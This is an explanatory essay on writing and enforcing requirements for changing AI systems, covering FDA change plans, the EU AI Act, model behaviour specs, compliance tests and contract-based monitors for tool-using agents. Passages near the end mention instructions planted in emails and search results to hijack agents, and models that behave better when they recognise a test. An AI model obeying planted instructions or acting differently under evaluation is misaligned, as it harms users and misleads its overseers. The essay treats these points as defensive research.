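In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) stays within a set margin of the original version's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it. In a variation, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan included no way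 to test predictions.

The FDA recommends testing each modified device against both the original version and the latest one, so that small losses do not build up unnoticed across releases. The agency also asks what stops developers from learning too much about a test set they reuse. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, but it may test again if the cause was unrelated to the plan.

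### Substantial modifications in the European Union

Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a high-risk system must pass a *conformity assessment*, a check against the Act's requirements, and another after a *substantial modification*. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined and documented in advance.

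The legal definition joins its conditions with "and" and "or" but has no brackets. Let N stand for "not planned", C for "affects compliance" and P for "alters the purpose". The definition could then mean either of two things:

N ∧ (C ∨ P)

(N ∧ C) ∨ P

A planned change of purpose requires a new assessment under the second formula but not under the first. The second seems safer, because evidence for one purpose may not support another.

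These rules do not yet bind makers of medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus did not change the definition of a substantial modification or the exemption for planned changes.

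Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after sale to check whether the systems still comply. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026. The Omnibus replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to their product, but also leaves them to choose the measurements and thresholds.

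The Act's rules on modified systems do not apply directly to aircraft. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for the systems themselves, such as accuracy and risk management. It does not have to take into account the rule on substantial modifications, so aviation regulators can decide separately when a retrained component needs a new approval.

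### One retrained model under both sets of rules

Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on adults' chest X-rays. Its sensitivity is 92% on images from fixed scanners and 80% on images from portable ones. A new hospital uses only portable scanners, so the company retrains the model on that hospital's images. Its change plan permits retraining if tests show that sensitivity is above 87%.

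| What the company does | United States, with an authorised plan | European Union, once the Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| Retrains as planned and passes every test | Releases the model and records the change | Needs no new assessment if the initial one covered the change |
| Retrains as planned but misses the sensitivity limit | Records the failure and does not release the model | Cannot rely on the plan, and probably needs a new assessment to release the model |
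| Retrains on children's X-rays and extends the product to children | Almost certainly needs a new submission | Needs a new assessment if the change was unplanned; if it was planned, the answer depends on the missing brackets |
| Installs the old model at the new hospital | Needs no new submission if this is within the authorised use | Needs no new assessment, but must monitor the model |

In the main case, where the company planned the change and passed its tests, the two regimes give the same result. The US guidance is more detailed about how to reach it. The company must state whether the new model will go to every hospital or only to the new hospital, and for a local version it must explain which local conditions justify the difference. In the EU, the exemption for systems that continue to learn may not cover this model, because the company retrains it in the laboratory. The company would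 then have to rely on the general definition of a substantial change, which excludes planned changes, except perhaps those that alter the model's purpose.

Passing the test takes a lot of data. If the retrained model's true sensitivity is 90%, the company needs about 720 X-rays of collapsed lungs for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the sensitivity exceeds 87%. If one X-ray in 20 shows the condition, the company must collect about 14,400 X-rays, which is more than 14 months of data from a hospital that takes 1,000 a month. The FDA also advises that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data. That is sensible for a model that every hospital will use, but a local version also needs a test on images from the new hospital that the company kept out of training.

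If the company first sells the software in the EU in 2027, the AI Act will apply to it only after a significant change in its design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without one. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But a product from 2027 will have had no initial assessment under the Act in which to plan changes, so it is unclear whether the company could retrain it without bringing it under the Act. This gives the company a reason not to update an ageing model. Medical-device law still applies to the product, including its rules on changes and monitoring.

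### Changes that no plan covers

A plan made in advance covers only the changes that somebody foresaw. The FDA accepts this limit and recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A change to the plan itself generally needs a new submission. This is reasonable, since routine retraining goes ahead quickly and a reviewer checks the changes that nobody foresaw. However, it delays urgent repairs that fall outside the plan, for instance when a new scanner makes a model unreliable.

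The objection that the context can change while the model stays the same is harder to answer. In terms of the satisfaction relation, both regimes require a new approval when the manufacturer changes the system (S) or its intended purpose, but not merely because the domain assumptions (D) have become false. Suppose one of the company's existing hospitals gradually replaces its fixed scanners with portable ones, so that the share of portable images rises from 10% to 60%. Even though the software is unchanged, the model's sensitivity at that hospital falls from about 91% to 85%, which is below the company's limit.

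Monitoring is meant to catch such cases. The questions that the FDA suggests for a plan include how the manufacturer will detect changes in performance among groups of patients, how it will respond to unknown risks, and whether it can return devices to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but it does not help the hospital with the new scanners, because the earlier model would still be used in the changed context.

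A stronger remedy would be to attach SPIs to the approval as well as to the safety case. From the two sensitivities, the company can calculate that the model will no longer meet its 87% limit once portable images exceed about 42% of the total. It can check that share in the image files every day, without waiting for confirmed diagnoses. The approval could then require a review once the share passes, say, 35%. But this works only for conditions that someone thought to measure. If a new treatment changed how collapsed lungs look on an X-ray, the share of portable images would stay the same, and the company would have to find the problem by checking a sample of the model's results against later diagnoses.

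## How are requirements written for language models and agents?

Software that detects collapsed lungs performs one task, so its makers can list the scanners and patients to test it on. There is no such list for a general language model, because the same model writes poems, explains leases and issues refunds for online shops, and the company that trained it does not know all of its uses. Its operational design domain (ODD) would have to include almost anything a person can type.

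The behaviour to specify also differs. A classifier gives one output for each input, but an *agent*, a language model that acts through software tools, takes a series of actions. Suppose a shop's agent looks up an order, asks for approval and refunds $40. Each action is acceptable by itself, but issuing the refund before getting approval would be wrong.

Developers write requirements for language models and agents as published behaviour documents, sets of graded test cases, and contracts that a program checks against the agent's actions.

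### Behaviour documents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework". Formal here means official, since the Spec is written in ordinary English. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

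The rules under these values differ in strength. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that root-level rules come only from the Spec itself, users can explicitly override user-level rules, and context alone can override guidelines. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. For example, if a developer tells the model to answer only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the model should write one.

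Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has moved further from rules. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the 2023 version as a set of short, precise rules for choosing between responses, taken from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current version favours broad values such as wisdom, argues for every value and rule, and addresses Claude directly.

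In terms of the satisfaction relation, "answer with one haiku" is a specification (S), because a program can check it from the output. "Wisdom" is closer to a requirement (R), and training has to produce behaviour that achieves it. Broad values can apply to situations nobody listed, but it is harder to tell whether a model has met them.

### Testing whether models follow the documents

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of compliance with the Spec. It has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, each conversation with a rubric that explains what compliance means in that case. A grading model scores each response five times from 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The older models scored lower partly because OpenAI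 trained them before it wrote some of the clauses.

The test has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so it gives little information about any single clause. At 95% confidence, a model that passed three out of three could still break the clause in up to 63% of similar conversations. The test also covers only everyday text conversations. Guo and Wolfe say OpenAI measures agents' behaviour with other, internal tests.

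In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) set a minimum requirement that a developer's model should satisfy the developer's own document when the same model is the judge. Anthropic's models did so in 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. The team chose prompts that would bring out both good and bad responses, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. A model can also pass by misreading a rule the same way when it responds and when it judges.

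Some low scores came from flaws in the wording of the rules. One OpenAI clause required the model to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Judges marked responses as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life but broke the requirement to stay generic.

### Contradictions and gaps

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such problems. They paired values from a list of more than 3,000, had models write requests that put the two values in conflict, and compared the responses of 12 models. They expected models to disagree most where the documents give unclear guidance.

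They then checked five OpenAI models against the 2025 Model Spec. All five failed together in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. If very different responses all fail, perhaps no response can comply with the spec. In one type of case, helping broke a safety rule, while refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions". However, the five models may instead share a fault from training, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

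The study also found that the specification lacks detail in places. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain homemade firearms. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, yet the judges rated every response compliant. A partial specification allows more than one kind of response, so this is a fault only if OpenAI wanted to require the more helpful one.

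A compliance score depends partly on which model judges the responses. The three judge models agreed with each other on only 68% to 77% of responses. One flagged 48% of 5,000 responses as problematic, while another flagged 36%. They disagreed, for instance, about whether an educational example of a loan-scoring formula needs a disclaimer about financial advice.

The new Spec may have removed some of these contradictions, but Mowshowitz points out that its five values often conflict and that many of its new examples have obvious answers. Such examples do not show a model how to handle difficult cases.

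### Test cases as the specification

Rubrics and test cases can also replace the written rule. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* defines an *evaluation-led specification* as a set of test cases D_eval, some measures m₁, m₂, … and a threshold τ for each. A version c of the system is acceptable if

mⱼ(B(c), D_eval) meets τⱼ, for every j

where B(c) is the system's behaviour. The version c includes the code, data, model, prompt and computing environment, so a change to any of them requires another run of the tests. For the refund agent, D_eval might be 300 past requests. One measure could be the share of correct decisions, with a threshold of 95%, and another the number of unapproved refunds, with a threshold of zero.

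In the paper, both the version c and the specification S depend on time, and cₜ must meet Sₜ at every moment t. This allows for change, but a team can also satisfy the requirement by lowering a threshold. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) rules out one form of this by forbidding a program that optimises an agent from ever changing the scoring criteria.

The main objection to test cases is that they cover only what somebody sampled. If the agent makes no unapproved refund in 300 independent requests, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% for requests of that kind. That result doesn't extend to requests about a product the shop starts selling next month. Aligned-PAC learning has the same limit, since its guarantees hold only for the distribution the requirements came from.

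Agents also vary from run to run, so Song uses pass^k, the share of cases in which all k runs succeed. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every case has a pass^5 of about 77%. Song requires 100% for safety rules, but a perfect score does not prove that failures never happen. An agent that discloses personal data in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of passing 20 cases five times each.

Graders also become part of the specification. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should in theory be enough for grading, but that adding rubrics made the grades more accurate. A team that replaces its grading model may therefore change the requirement even if the written text stays the same.

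### Contracts over sequences of actions

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, return to temporal logic. Their tool, ContrAgent, records an agent's tool calls as a *trace* and checks it against *assume-guarantee contracts*. The *assumption* is a condition on the environment, such as the results that tools return. The *guarantee* is what the agent must do if the assumption holds. A session complies with the contract if

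assumption → guarantee

The building blocks are simple tests that need no language model. Call(refund) is true when the agent calls the refund tool, OutHas checks a tool's result, and Cnt counts calls. In one of the paper's examples, approval must come before any refund, and no refund may exceed $42. With p U q meaning that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it, the guarantee is

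(¬Call(refund) U Call(approve)) ∧ G (Call(refund) → amount ≤ 42)

Suppose the assumption is always true and the agent proposes five calls:

| Step | Proposed call | Check | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | No refund so far | ACTIVE: allowed |
| 2 | Refund $30 | No approval yet | FAIL: blocked |
| 3 | Ask for approval | The first condition is now met | ACTIVE: allowed |
| 4 | Refund $50 | Over the limit | FAIL: blocked |
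| 5 | Refund $40 | Approval came first, and the amount is within the limit | ACTIVE: allowed |

ACTIVE means that nothing has permanently broken the assumption or the guarantee. When the monitor blocks a call, it removes the call from the trace and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can try again.

As in FRET, small differences in wording matter. The operator U requires an approval to happen eventually, so a session in which a customer only asks about opening hours would fail when it ends. Adding "∨ G ¬Call(refund)" to the first condition solves this. Call(approve) records only that the agent asked for approval, so if the answer matters, the engineer should test the result with OutHas. The limit applies to each refund separately, so a shop that wants at most one refund per session must add Cnt(refund) ≤ 1.

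The assumption needs equal care. Suppose a contract assumes that the approval service never returns an error. After a single error the verdict becomes IDLE, meaning the assumption has failed for good. When engineers evaluate a recorded session with such an error, a $50 refund no longer counts against the agent. The braking formula in which one dark moment removed every obligation had the same weakness. In live use the monitor also reacts to a broken assumption, for instance by withholding the faulty result from the agent. An engineer who wants the $42 limit to hold even after an error should put it in a contract without that assumption.

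Because the contracts are formal, a program can search them for contradictions, which prose documents do not allow. ContrAgent tests whether at least one trace satisfies all the assumptions and guarantees, but this misses some conflicts. Suppose one guarantee requires a refund immediately after every complaint and another forbids refunds. A session without complaints satisfies both, so the test reports no conflict, although the agent cannot comply with both once somebody complains. FRET's realisability check addresses this kind of problem by considering every possible input.

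### How well do the contracts work?

Xiao and colleagues tested live enforcement on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some tasks and forbids others.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
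| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, the prompted agent blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This is strong evidence that a program enforces a clear rule more reliably than a prompt does. It is weaker evidence about writing the rules, because the contracts were built from the benchmark's own structured procedures.

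The team also replayed the contracts over other data, 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions from 23 models, and the contracts caught 75% of them. For the model used in the live test, the contracts caught only 55% of 95 sessions. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to gaps in the contracts, not to errors in reading the traces, so the 98% may not carry over to different tasks.

Two further tests used recorded sessions. On AgentDojo, where attackers plant instructions in emails and search results, contracts reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. However, the team wrote these contracts using the benchmark's list of legitimate actions for each task, which a real deployment may not have. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records, the contracts flagged 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records they flagged were unsafe. The harms they missed depended on meaning, which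 tool calls do not reveal.

A final benchmark, τ²-bench, shows why engineers should weigh violations as well as count them. There was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking any of 37 procedural rules. But in 97% to 99% of its successful sessions it broke the same rule, which forbids sending text to the user and calling a tool in one turn. When that rule was excluded, its score rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three areas tested.

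Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so independent tests would be useful.

### A contract for the life of the agent

ContrAgent needs someone to decide what belongs in a contract and when to revise it. Song proposes a broader, five-part contract for this purpose. The letters A and G have different meanings in it than in assume-guarantee contracts, where A is the assumption and G the guarantee.

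| Part | Meaning | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| C | Context and preconditions | The customer has logged in, and the order record and refund policy are available |
| I | Input | A refund request |
| A | Acceptable outcomes | A refund within policy, a justified refusal or a referral to a person |
| V | Verdict | Code checks the amount, and a model grades the explanation |
| G | Operating envelope | Limits on time, cost and tool calls, and absolute prohibitions |

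Most of this contract is structured English, so a program cannot search it for contradictions as ContrAgent can, but it can include rules about the quality of an explanation. Each rule has a permanent number, and each test scenario refers to the rules it checks. Engineers classify every production run against the contract, which helps them tell a faulty agent from a missing scenario or an ambiguous rule.

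A central rule is that a program must not treat missing evidence as evidence of absence. In Song's executable example, a program must find 600 kilowatts across two data centres. One has 400 kilowatts available, and the other's record is missing. Ordinary code treats the missing record as zero and reports a shortage of 200 kilowatts. The version that follows the contract reports that it has insufficient evidence. If the second site has a confirmed capacity of zero, both versions correctly report the shortage.

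That example contains three test cases and no language model. A second example, with invented figures, describes an agent that moderates product reviews. A new prompt raises the overall pass rate from 91% to 93.5% but lets through three reviews that contain personal data, so the safety rule blocks the release. The counts in the table give 95.5% instead of 93.5%, but this doesn't affect the argument. Neither example shows that teams who use the method build safer agents, and Song calls a controlled study the most important next step.

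### Safety, fairness and robustness

| Form | Safety | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour document | In words | In words, usually without a measure or tolerance | In words |
| Test cases and rubrics | As a failure rate on the sample | As a gap between groups, or between matched cases | As a score on reworded requests |
| ContrAgent contract | As a rule about tool calls | Only as limits on the procedure or the data used | As a rule that holds for every wording |
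| Song's contract | As prohibitions and test targets | Through test scenarios | Through test scenarios and repeated runs |

ContrAgent's contracts are weakest on fairness because each formula covers a single session, while group and individual fairness both require comparing sessions. A contract can forbid the agent from passing a customer's nationality to a credit tool, but a shop would need test cases or a separate monitor to compare refund rates between groups.

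The limit similarly covers only part of robustness. It holds at $42 however a customer phrases the request, because the program checks the amount and not the conversation. But if two customers make the same complaint in different words, one may still receive $40 and the other nothing, and both sessions comply with the limit. Matched test cases can reveal this difference, but only for the wordings tested.

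### Where does the fixed context go?

The values in behaviour documents are supposed to guide the model in situations beyond any fixed list, but the tests still use a fixed set of conversations. One root-level rule in the new Model Spec helps by telling the model to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like an evaluation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. Test results would be useless if a model behaved better whenever it recognised a test. Mowshowitz asks why the rule covers only side effects rather than all effects. The documents can also become outdated. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes "constancy" among its criteria for judging an AI constitution, because a principle may depend on circumstances that later change.

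An evaluation-led specification requires the team to keep the test cases current instead of fixing the context. The formula with Sₜ expresses this requirement but does not show when the old cases stopped being representative. Song partly addresses this problem by flagging production runs that resemble no existing scenario. The contract can also set a maximum age for data, such as 15 minutes, after which the agent must abstain. If a supplier replaces the model, the team must treat the replacement as a new release and rerun the tests.

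ContrAgent drops one part of the assumption, because its verdict on a trace does not depend on which model produced the trace. It moves other parts into the contract's assumptions, where a program can check them during every session. This improves on an unwritten assumption, but it works only for conditions that the monitor can observe. If the shop's refund policy changes and nobody updates the contract, the monitor will keep enforcing the old $42 limit. Likewise, if the shop replaces its refund tool with one called "credit", Call(refund) is never true, and the contract does not limit refunds until an engineer updates it. Song keeps tool names out of the contract for this reason, so the rule stays valid, but somebody still has to connect it to the new tool.
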